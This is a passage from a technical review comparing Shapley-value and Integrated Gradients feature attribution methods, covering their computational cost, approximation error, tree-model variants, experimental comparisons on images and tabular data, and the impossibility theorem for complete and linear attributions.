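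In practice, KernelSHAP samples sets of features, often pairing each set with its complement. *Shapley Values* (2025) compares these paired sets with paired orderings on an example with ten features. For the same number of samples, the orderings gave much smaller errors, but a pair of orderings takes 20 evaluations, compared with two for a pair of sets. The paper therefore favors KernelSHAP when evaluations take up most of the computing time.

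Sampling sets without replacement should also help, because each evaluation then adds a new set to the regression. Aanes (2026), in *Approximate Shapley value estimation using sampling without replacement and variance estimation*, built a method that does this, but it performed about the same as shapr, an existing package that can draw the same set twice.

### How many points IG needs

The error of IG comes from replacing an integral with a sum. *Explainability of genotype embedding models through observed cohort paths* (2026) gives a standard bound for a sum that samples the gradient at the end of each of $m$ equal intervals. If the gradient changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance, the error in the total is at most

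$$\frac{L\,\lVert x - x'\rVert^2}{2m}$$

where $\lVert x - x'\rVert$ is the length of the line. For the cube of a sum, $L = 72$ and the squared length is 26, so the bound with ten points is 93.6. The actual error is 33.48. Doubling the number of points halves the bound, and *Causal Integrated Gradients* reports the same rate for its own variant of IG on simulated data. To reduce the error tenfold, IG with this rule needs about ten times as many points, while Shapley sampling needs 100 times as many orderings.

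Since $L$ is rarely known, users check completeness by comparing the sum of the attributions with $f(x) - f(x')$. Sundararajan and colleagues suggest increasing the number of points if the two don't approximately agree. They report that 20 to 300 points are usually enough to approximate the integral to within 5%, but they used 100 to 1,000 for a highly nonlinear translation network.

Captum's *Integrated Gradients*, part of a library for explaining PyTorch models, and Seldon's *integrated gradients* both currently use 50 points by default, near the low end of that range. They place and weight the points by the Gauss-Legendre rule, which is exact with $m$ points if the slopes along the line are polynomials of degree at most $2m - 1$. Two points are therefore enough for the cube of a sum, whose slope along the line is $108t^2$. The points are at about $t = 0.211$ and $t = 0.789$, where the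 slopes are 4.82 and 67.18, and the average is 36.

Feng, Yang and colleagues (2026) designed a network around this rule in *A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs*. The network works on graphs, such as molecules, and uses only linear and quadratic operations. Each block at most doubles the polynomial degree, so the output after $L$ blocks has degree at most $2^L$. IG can then be computed exactly, apart from rounding, with $2^{L-1}$ points. Three blocks need four points, but ten would need 512. The guarantee doesn't cover ReLU or other non-polynomial operations.

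In a ReLU network, the gradient is constant between kinks and jumps at each one. ExactLine finds all the kinks on the line and computes IG exactly for piecewise linear networks. *Riemann Sum Optimization for Accurate Integrated Gradients Computation* (Swain and Singhi, 2024) reports that this method needs about 14,000 gradients per image for large models.

Swain and Singhi also measured how far ordinary sums miss the correct total, using the image classifier InceptionV3 on about 40,000 photographs. The relative error was 71% with 16 points, 37% with 32, 17% with 64 and 6.6% with 128, still above the 5% standard. The gradients changed fastest about a tenth of the way from black to the full image, where the objects became visible to the network. Concentrating the points there cut the error with 16 points to 40% but made almost no difference with 128.

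Averaging over baselines multiplies these numbers. *XU-RS* (2026), which explains a measure of a language model's uncertainty, used IG with 128 baselines. It used 512 points along the path for 123 of the baselines and 2,048 for the other five, for a total of 73,216 gradients.

### What the completeness check can miss

A correct total doesn't guarantee correct attributions, because errors in different features can cancel. Suppose $f = x_1^2 - x_2^2 + x_3$, with baseline (0, 0, 0) and explicand (1, 1, 1). IG gives 1, −1 and 1. If we sample the gradient only at the explicand, we get 2, −2 and 1. Both lists sum to 1, the change in the output, so checking the total reveals no error, even though the first two attributions in the second list are double their correct values. Swain and Singhi note that the error in the total is only a lower bound on the combined error of the attributions.

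*Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* (2026) shows this on a real network. The paper divides a change in output among 16,384 routes through the network's layers. With only eight integration steps, the total was within 1% of the correct value. The list of the most important routes needed more steps to stabilize. At 64 steps, it overlapped by more than 90% with the list from 512 steps on the vast majority of images. Someone who needs a reliable ranking should therefore also increase the number of points and check whether the individual attributions change.

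### Decision trees

Computing Shapley values requires only the model's outputs, so it works even for a model that runs on someone else's server. IG requires partial derivatives. Changing each feature slightly and comparing the outputs gives estimates of these, but that takes about $n$ evaluations at every point on the line, which removes IG's computational advantage.

Sampling gradients doesn't work for decision trees. A tree applies a series of tests, such as whether income exceeds a threshold, and each sequence of results leads to a leaf with a fixed output. The gradient is zero everywhere except at the thresholds, where the output jumps and the gradient doesn't exist. Sampled gradients therefore give every feature an attribution of zero, however many points one uses. For this reason, Sundararajan and Najmi say that IG doesn't apply to tree ensembles, which add up or average the outputs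 of many trees.

Lundberg and two colleagues showed in 2018 that the structure of trees makes exact Shapley values cheap to compute. Their algorithm is TreeSHAP. For baseline Shapley, the reason is easiest to see one leaf at a time:

1. For each feature on the route to a leaf, check whether the explicand's value leads toward the leaf, and whether the baseline's value does. If neither does for some feature, no mixture of the two inputs reaches the leaf.
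2. Let $a$ be the number of features for which only the explicand's value leads there, and $b$ the number for which only the baseline's value does. A mixture reaches the leaf when all $a$ features have switched and none of the $b$ features have.
3. In a random ordering, a given one of the $a$ features completes this condition with probability $(a-1)!\,b!/(a+b)!$. It gets the leaf's output times this probability.
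4. A given one of the $b$ features ends the condition with probability $a!\,(b-1)!/(a+b)!$. It gets minus the leaf's output times this probability.

By linearity, adding the results over all leaves and trees gives the Shapley values. Suppose a tree outputs 1 if $x_1 \geq 2$ and $x_2 \geq 0.8$, and 0 otherwise, with baseline (0, 0) and explicand (5, 1). The leaf with output 1 has $a = 2$ and $b = 0$, so each feature gets 1/2.

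TreeSHAP's running time is proportional to $TLD^2$, where $T$ is the number of trees, $L$ the number of leaves and $D$ the depth. For 100 trees with 64 leaves each and a depth of 6, this product is 230,400, whether the data have 20 features or 2,000.

The result is exact only for the chosen value function, and TreeSHAP offers two. The interventional version averages over a set of baselines, as in random-baseline Shapley. The path-dependent version estimates conditional expectations from the share of training examples that went down each branch. Sundararajan and Najmi found its assumptions unclear, and Lundberg told them that it assumes the features follow the distribution "generated by the tree".

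### Generalized Integrated Gradients

TreeSHAP's shortcut requires the output to be a sum over trees. Lenders often convert a model's score into a rank among applicants, or feed the scores of trees and neural networks into another network. The output is then a nonlinear function of the trees, so one can no longer explain each tree separately and add the results. Merrill, Ward and colleagues at the lending-software company ZestFinance developed a method for such models in *Generalized Integrated Gradients* (2019).

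Their method follows the straight line, as IG does, and records every point where a feature crosses one of the trees' thresholds. Between these points the model is smooth, so the method integrates the gradient as usual. At a crossing, it attributes the jump in the output to the feature that crossed. For example, if the model is $(x_1 + x_2)^3$ with a jump of 10 added at $x_1 = 2$, the smooth part gives attributions of 180 and 36 at (5, 1), and the jump raises the first to 190. The attributions sum to 226, the full change in the output.

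If several features reach thresholds at the same point, the method applies Shapley's formula there. Each of the $k$ features can be just below or just above its threshold, which gives $2^k$ combinations. The model's outputs for these combinations are the value function of a small game, whose Shapley values divide the jump among the features. This could take a lot of computation for large $k$, but Merrill and colleagues found that typically no more than a few crossings in a thousand involved more than one feature. For the rare large cases, Ward and colleagues suggest sampling. They also give an algorithm that finds the crossings by splitting the line wherever it meets a threshold. In the worst case, it visits every leaf of every tree.

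For the tree that requires $x_1 \geq 2$ and $x_2 \geq 0.8$, the line from (0, 0) to (5, 1) crosses the first threshold at $t = 0.4$ and the second at $t = 0.8$. The output jumps only at the second crossing, so $x_2$ gets all the credit, whereas TreeSHAP with the same baseline gives each feature 1/2. If the second threshold is lowered to 0.4, the line crosses both thresholds at once, and both methods give each feature 1/2. If it is lowered to 0.39, $x_1$ crosses last and gets all the credit. A tiny change in a learned threshold can move all the credit from one feature to the other, while TreeSHAP's attributions stay the same.

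Merrill and colleagues prove that their method is the only one that satisfies a list of axioms, one of which requires attributions to depend only on the model's behavior near the path. This axiom rules out baseline Shapley, which uses the model's values at the corners of the box. The proof covers only thresholds on single features, so it doesn't apply to a jump where $x_1 + x_2$ passes 3. Merrill and colleagues also describe their attributions as objective because users don't have to choose a value function, but users still have to choose the baseline.

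### GradientSHAP

GradientSHAP estimates expected gradients by drawing a random baseline together with a random position $\alpha$ on the line, then averaging over many draws. The SHAP software library, named after Lundberg and Lee's method, uses 200 draws by default.

Despite GradientSHAP's name, more draws don't in general bring its results closer to Shapley values. With (0, 0) as the only baseline, the estimates for the cube of a sum converge to 180 and 36, while the Shapley values are 170 and 46. Sarpong and Commey nevertheless describe GradientSHAP as an estimator of the expected Shapley value. *Expected Gradients*, from the R package innsight, uses GradSHAP as another name for expected gradients but also calls the results approximate Shapley values. The approximation is exact for models on which IG and baseline Shapley agree, such as multilinear functions. Captum's *GradientShap* states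 that its own approximation assumes independent features and additive effects. It can also add random noise to the explicand, so that the estimate averages over nearby inputs too.

The sampling error can be larger than the difference between IG and baseline Shapley. In this example, one draw gives $540\alpha^2$ for $x_1$, which has a mean of 180 and a standard deviation of about 161. With 200 draws the typical error is still about 11, while the two methods differ by 10. Two well-placed points gave IG exactly, so random draws make sense mainly when there are many baselines to average over.

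### DeepSHAP

DeepSHAP approximates Shapley values for neural networks without sampling orderings. It builds on DeepLIFT, which runs the network on the explicand and the baseline and compares the activations. For an operation with one input, such as ReLU, DeepLIFT divides the change in the output by the change in the input. For a small operation with several inputs, such as a product, DeepSHAP can use the Shapley value of that operation alone. DeepSHAP then passes the credit backward through the network, layer by layer.

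Each baseline takes roughly one forward and one backward pass, so computation grows in proportion to the number of baselines. The SHAP documentation recommends 100 or 1,000 baselines instead of the whole training set. The error from sampling baselines is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of their number, so going from 100 to 1,000 reduces it by a factor of about three.

Working layer by layer introduces an error that more baselines don't remove. Because of this error, the attributions for $x_1x_2x_3$ depend on which two features the network multiplies first.

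On the cube of a sum, DeepSHAP can match either family, depending on how the network computes the function. Suppose the input is (5, 1) and the baseline is (0, 0). If the network first computes $s = x_1 + x_2$ and then cubes it, a change of 6 in $s$ changes the output by 216, or 36 per unit, so the attributions are 180 and 36, as under IG. If the network computes the expanded form, $x_1^3 + 3x_1^2x_2 + 3x_1x_2^2 + x_2^3$, the terms are 125, 75, 15 and 1. DeepSHAP splits each of the two mixed terms equally between the inputs, so the attributions are 170 and 46, as under baseline Shapley.

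DeepSHAP is not always exact for linear and ReLU layers with a single baseline, although Sarpong and Commey describe it that way. For $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1)$ with baseline (0, 0) and explicand (2, 1), the output rises from 0 to 2 while the ReLU's input rises by 3, so DeepSHAP gives 4/3 and 2/3. IG gives the same attributions, but baseline Shapley gives 3/2 and 1/2.

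## What experiments show about the two families

Baseline Shapley and IG usually give similar attributions on models with a few features, but on images they can differ so much that neither is a useful estimate of the other. Experiments can measure this difference much more easily than they can show which attributions are better, because many tests favor one kind of path.

### Small models

Feng and colleagues simulated 10,000 examples from known functions, fitted ReLU networks to them, and computed both kinds of attribution for 100 inputs. Every feature ranged from −1 to 2, with its baseline at the midpoint, 0.5. Their first function was a sum of five single-feature functions. The methods agree exactly on such a sum, but they differed slightly on the fitted network because it only approximates the sum.

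The second function had eight features and several kinds of interaction:

$$f = x_1 + \dots + x_8 + x_1x_2 + 0.5\,x_3x_4^2 + 2\max(x_5, x_6) + 1.5\,|x_7 + x_8|$$

The methods agree on $x_1x_2$ and diverge on the other three interactions. No feature is more than 1.5 from its baseline, so the gap between their attributions on $0.5\,x_3x_4^2$ is at most about 0.28. On $2\max(x_5, x_6)$, the gap can approach 1.5 when the two features are almost equal and IG gives the whole change to the larger one.

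Fitting a network did not make the differences much larger. Feng and colleagues concluded that the differences were "not excessively big" and recommended baseline Shapley because it also works on decision trees. This makes baseline Shapley more convenient, but their simulations don't show which attributions are more accurate.

*Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models* (2022) scored six methods on two data sets. A deletion test replaces the explicand's features with baseline values one at a time, from highest attribution to lowest, and records the output after each replacement. The faster the output falls, the better the score. An insertion test starts from the baseline and adds the explicand's values in the same order. KernelSHAP scored best overall, but IG scored nearly as well and ran much faster. Ranking features by Shapley value gives the best possible score under a condition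 stated in the paper, but the paper also gives an example where it doesn't.

*Model free variable importance for high dimensional data* reports a similar result for cohort Shapley, which estimates $v(S)$ from observed cases that resemble the explicand on the features in $S$. On a physics problem with 16 variables, an IG version of the method scored almost as well as the exact Shapley values. On a chemistry problem with 1,024 variables, this version scored much higher than Shapley values estimated by random sampling, since a small systematic error can do less harm than a large sampling error.

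### Paths that leave the training data

Ward and colleagues found that baseline Shapley, which uses edge paths, gave less consistent attributions than Generalized Integrated Gradients, which uses the straight line. They worked at Zest AI, which developed Generalized Integrated Gradients.

The training data had two features and two classes, with 300 points scattered around (0, 0) and 300 around (1, 1). An ensemble of trees was trained on this data, and its predictions were explained at 20 points on the line $x_1 = x_2$, using all 600 training points as baselines. The ensemble was then retrained with 25, 100 or 200 extra points spread evenly over a wider area, but the baselines stayed the same.

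Without extra points, baseline Shapley and the straight-line method both gave the two features nearly equal attributions. With 100 extra points, baseline Shapley attributed more than twice as much to the first feature as to the second for some inputs, and with 200 the ratio reached about 6. The straight-line attributions stayed fairly stable.

Ward and colleagues attribute this to how close the paths stay to the training data. The straight line from (0, 0) to (1, 1) stays close, but the edge paths go through (1, 0) or (0, 1), where the original data are about 500 times as sparse as at the line's midpoint. The ensemble's outputs at those corners therefore depended heavily on the few extra points.

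However, the Shapley values shifted at least partly because the ensemble learned the probabilities at the corners from the extra points. Ward and colleagues generated the classes from a formula that makes the probability of the second class practically 0 at (0, 0) and (0, 1), and practically 1 at (1, 0) and (1, 1). For this true function, baseline Shapley gives 1 to the first feature and 0 to the second. IG gives each about 1/2, because both features matter equally near the middle of the line, where the probability changes. The ensemble's Shapley values moved toward those of the true function, while its straight-line attributions hardly moved because they were already close to the true function's.

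Ward and colleagues say that neither method is simply better, but they prefer the straight line when nothing else settles the choice, because it usually stays closer to the data. This was bound to be true in their experiment because the two features rise together. With yes-or-no features, only the corners can be real inputs.

Sometimes both kinds of path pass through inputs unlike any in the data. Suppose a model stores a person's job as one yes-or-no feature per occupation, the baseline is a nurse and the explicand is a teacher. The edge paths go through a person with both jobs or a person with neither, and the straight line goes through a person who is half nurse and half teacher. With a black baseline image, the dimmed copies on the straight line look more natural to people than the partly blacked-out images on the edge paths, but a training set of well-lit photographs may contain nothing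 like either.

Cohort Shapley avoids artificial inputs by averaging only observed outputs. Conditional Shapley also aims to avoid artificial inputs, but both methods can give credit to features that the model doesn't use.

### Image classifiers

Schut and colleagues made the most direct comparison on images, using their method that moves pixels in random groups. Baseline Shapley and IG are the two extremes of this method.

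The first experiment used a small network that classifies grayscale pictures of clothing from the Fashion MNIST data set. For 40 pictures, it estimated baseline Shapley from 10,000 random orderings and measured how far other attributions were from that estimate. The measure divides the squared error by the squared size of the Shapley attributions, so giving every pixel zero would score 1. IG scored above 1.1, so by this measure it was a worse estimate of baseline Shapley than giving every pixel zero.

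Switching the pixels in eight groups brought the error close to zero. Eight groups are enough to produce images that mix bright and blank pixels, so the network's response to such mixtures probably accounts for most of the gap.

The groups also save a lot of computation. On ResNet-50, a standard network for classifying photographs, one ordering took 696 seconds for baseline Shapley and 0.23 seconds with eight groups. Schut and colleagues averaged 1,024 orderings per image, which takes about four minutes with eight groups, compared with about five seconds for the 256 gradients they used for IG.

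The deletion tests used about 1,000 images per network. The score is the network's average output as pixels are removed, so lower is better. SmoothGrad, one of the methods in the table, averages attributions over noisy copies of the image.

| Method | Fashion MNIST | ResNet-50 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight groups (close to baseline Shapley) | 0.057 | 0.014 | 0.023 |
| IG | 0.216 | 0.060 | 0.118 |
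| IG with SmoothGrad | 0.093 | 0.033 | 0.075 |
| Random order | 0.537 | 0.160 | 0.514 |

IG did much better than a random order on all three networks, but its scores were about four to five times those of the eight-group method.

The deletion test suits baseline Shapley because it changes the explicand into the baseline one pixel at a time. It therefore follows an edge path in reverse, passing through images that mix explicand and baseline pixels, which baseline Shapley uses and IG doesn't.

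This advantage shrinks when the test replaces pixels with values that differ from the attribution baseline. Schut and colleagues tried five baselines on ResNet-50: black, white, the average color, random noise and a blurred copy of the image. When the attributions and the test both used black, the eight-group method scored 0.011 and IG scored 0.031 (lower is better). When the attributions used black and the test used white, IG did better, with 0.080 against 0.183. The eight-group method was better in all five cases with matching baselines, but in only 12 of the 20 with different ones.

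### Why attributions are hard to score

Deletion tests have the same realism problem as edge paths. A photograph with a third of its pixels blacked out is unlike the images in the training data. If the output falls, the deleted pixels may have contained evidence for the class, or the blacked-out areas themselves may have changed the output.

One alternative, called ROAR, replaces the highest-ranked pixels throughout the data set and trains a new network on the altered images. The new network can adapt to the replacements, so a large loss of accuracy suggests that the original pixels carried useful information. But the test measures what a new network can learn from the remaining pixels, which may differ from what the original network used. The pattern of replaced pixels can also reveal an image's class, so another test, ROAD, fills in those pixels in a way designed to reveal less about the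 class.

Researchers also check whether attributions fall on the object in an image. This test works only if the network relies on the object. If the network recognizes a boat by the water around it, a correct explanation would highlight the water and get a low score.

*Model free variable importance for high dimensional data* traces the difficulty to a lack of any ground truth for importance. There are many ways to change an input and combine the effects, and methods mostly differ in how they define importance, not in how well they estimate an agreed quantity. Simulated data don't fully solve this. Baseline Shapley and IG agree on a sum of single-feature functions, where the right attributions are hardly in dispute, but they disagree on a minimum or a maximum, where knowing the exact function doesn't settle which one is right.

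### Changing the path

On images, IG often produces speckled attribution maps, with strongly positive and negative pixels side by side. Andrei Kapishnikov and colleagues tried to reduce this speckling in 2021 with Guided IG. At each step, the method changes only the features with the smallest partial derivatives, so that the path avoids regions where the output changes sharply for unrelated reasons. Because the path depends on the model, Guided IG is not guaranteed to satisfy linearity.

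In Schut and colleagues' deletion tests on ResNet-50, whether Guided IG did better than IG depended on a detail of the implementation. The version described in the original Guided IG paper scored 0.102, worse than IG's 0.060 (lower is better). A later software version, which by default lets more features change at each step, scored 0.044.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution*, change the path without using the model. They argue that the straight line introduces fine texture and noise as early as the main shapes, which causes erratic gradients. Their method treats the difference between the image and the baseline as a matrix and splits it into simple patterns by singular value decomposition:

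$$\gamma(\alpha) = x' + \sum_i \phi_i(\alpha)\,\sigma_i u_i v_i^{\top}$$

Each product $u_i v_i^{\top}$ is one pattern and $\sigma_i$ is its strength. The factor $\phi_i(\alpha)$ grows from 0 to 1 along the path and starts earlier for stronger patterns, which usually represent broad shapes. An overlap setting controls how much the patterns grow at the same time. When this setting is at its maximum of 1, the path is the straight line.

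Kim and colleagues scored methods by the insertion score minus the deletion score, so higher is better. On photographs from the ImageNet data set, the results were:

| Network | IG | Guided IG | Spectral IG |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 0.159 | 0.251 | 0.342 |
| VGG16 | 0.240 | 0.281 | 0.374 |
| InceptionV3 | 0.192 | 0.303 | 0.378 |

Spectral IG had the best score in seven of the nine combinations of three data sets and three networks. It also came first in the ROAR and ROAD tests, and it took only 16% longer than IG. None of the nine other methods tested was based on Shapley values, so the results don't show how Spectral IG's path compares with edge paths.

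Kim and colleagues caution that adding the patterns in an optimal order doesn't guarantee a faithful explanation. In a small trial on text classification, their method came close to IG only when the overlap was large. This suggests that adding broad patterns first helps mainly with images.

Kim and colleagues also say that Spectral IG keeps all of IG's axiomatic guarantees, but it doesn't keep symmetry as defined for IG. A counterexample is a two-by-two-pixel image with a black baseline, in which every pixel is white (1) except the bottom right one, which is black (0). The strongest pattern raises the top left pixel to 1.17 and the top right one to only 0.72, before the second pattern brings both to 1. If the model multiplies these two pixels, IG gives each 1/2, while Spectral IG with its default overlap gives the top left about 0.28 and the top right about 0.72. Kim and colleagues prove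 the weaker property that if rotating or flipping the image never changes the model's output, the attributions rotate or flip with the image.

The bottom right pixel rises to about 0.45 and then falls back to 0, so the path is not monotone either. Spectral IG can therefore give negative attributions even when no step toward the explicand lowers the output.

Myana, Jha and Wu (2026), in *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*, keep the straight line and change how each step's credit is divided. If $g_i$ is the model's slope in feature $i$ at the current point, that feature gets the share

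$$w_i = \frac{e^{g_i^2/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{g_j^2/\tau}}$$

of the change in output. The setting $\tau$ controls how evenly the method spreads credit, and Myana and colleagues recommend a value of 3.

Across eleven networks, the method's attributions were on average about 47 times as stable under small perturbations to the image as those of the next-best method, and their overlap with the objects in the images improved by about 24%. The ranking of pixels hardly improved. On insertion, deletion and similar tests, the method led by an average of 0.44% on ImageNet and trailed by 0.40% on a data set of pet photographs.

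Some of the stability comes from spreading credit more evenly. Giving every pixel an equal share would be perfectly stable but would explain nothing about the prediction. Two of the three stability measures also favor methods with small attributions. On the third, which adjusts for size, the method improved on the next-best one by a factor of about 1.4 to 13 across six ImageNet networks.

The shares add up to 1, so they satisfy completeness, but they violate the dummy axiom. A feature that the model doesn't use has a slope of 0, and $e^0 = 1$, so its share is never zero. For $f = x_1$ with a second, unused feature and $\tau = 3$, the unused feature gets 42% of the credit.

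### A limit for complete and linear methods

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that, in general, we can't safely infer from a positive attribution that raising the feature would raise the output, or from a zero attribution that the feature doesn't matter. People often make both inferences. The theorem covers all methods that satisfy completeness and a form of linearity, including baseline Shapley and IG.

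When a model is a sum of single-feature functions, the linearity condition requires each feature to get the attribution it would get if its own function were the whole model. Together with completeness, this means that if a model depends on only one feature, that feature's attribution is the output at the explicand minus the average output at the baselines, regardless of the model's output at other inputs.

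Suppose a model's only feature is 0 at the baseline and 2 at the explicand. One model is $f(x) = x/2$. Another is $f(x) = x$ up to 1.5 and $f(x) = 3 - x$ beyond that. Both models output 0 at the baseline and 1 at the explicand, so every complete method gives the feature an attribution of 1. But raising the feature slightly above 2 increases the first model's output and decreases the second's.

The theorem extends this to any two patterns of behavior near the explicand. Suppose someone uses only the attributions to decide which of the two patterns a model follows. Let $p$ be the lowest probability of a correct decision among all models that follow the first pattern, and $q$ the same for the second. Then

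$$p + q \leq 1$$

Tossing a coin gives $p = q = 1/2$, so no rule based on the attributions has a better guarantee than guessing.

There are two conditions:

- The feature can take a continuous range of values around the explicand, and at least some baselines lie outside the neighborhood that the question is about.
- The possible models include functions that follow either pattern in this neighborhood and are piecewise linear, with two pieces, outside it. ReLU networks of moderate size meet this condition.

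For linear models, which don't meet the second condition, attributions can reveal the model exactly. The theorem also concerns guarantees over all possible models, but training could favor models for which attributions are informative, and someone who knows how a model was trained might do better than guessing.

Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also looked at average performance. They considered the simple models $ax^n - x$ at $x = 1$, with $a$ drawn from a normal distribution and baselines whose average $n$th power is between 1/2 and 1. The attribution and the slope have different signs in 25% to 50% of these cases.

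They then trained ten neural networks on each of eight data sets, five tabular and three image. For 20 inputs per data set, they varied one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and recorded the outputs. They tested how well the attributions predicted whether raising the feature would increase the output, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to the feature. SHAP and IG performed close to random guessing in almost all of these tests. Plain gradients and other methods that look only near the explicand sometimes did much better on tabular data, but on images all the methods were close to random guessing.

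For questions about very small changes to the input, the gradient has a guarantee that complete and linear methods lack, because it directly measures the model's response at the explicand. It can still fail for larger changes.

The theorem does not settle how well attributions can be used to answer questions about the comparison with the baseline. Completeness and deletion tests that use the same baseline both concern that comparison. Schut and colleagues point out that their method satisfies both axioms and still does well on deletion tests.

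To learn how a model behaves near the explicand, Bilodeau and colleagues suggest running it on many nearby inputs. Suppose the output can't change faster than the features do, and someone wants to know whether changes of up to 5% in the features can move the output by more than 1%. By their formula, five random trials detect such an effect of a single feature with over 90% probability. For ten features together, reaching the same probability takes about 20,000 trials, because the number of trials needed grows exponentially with the number of features.
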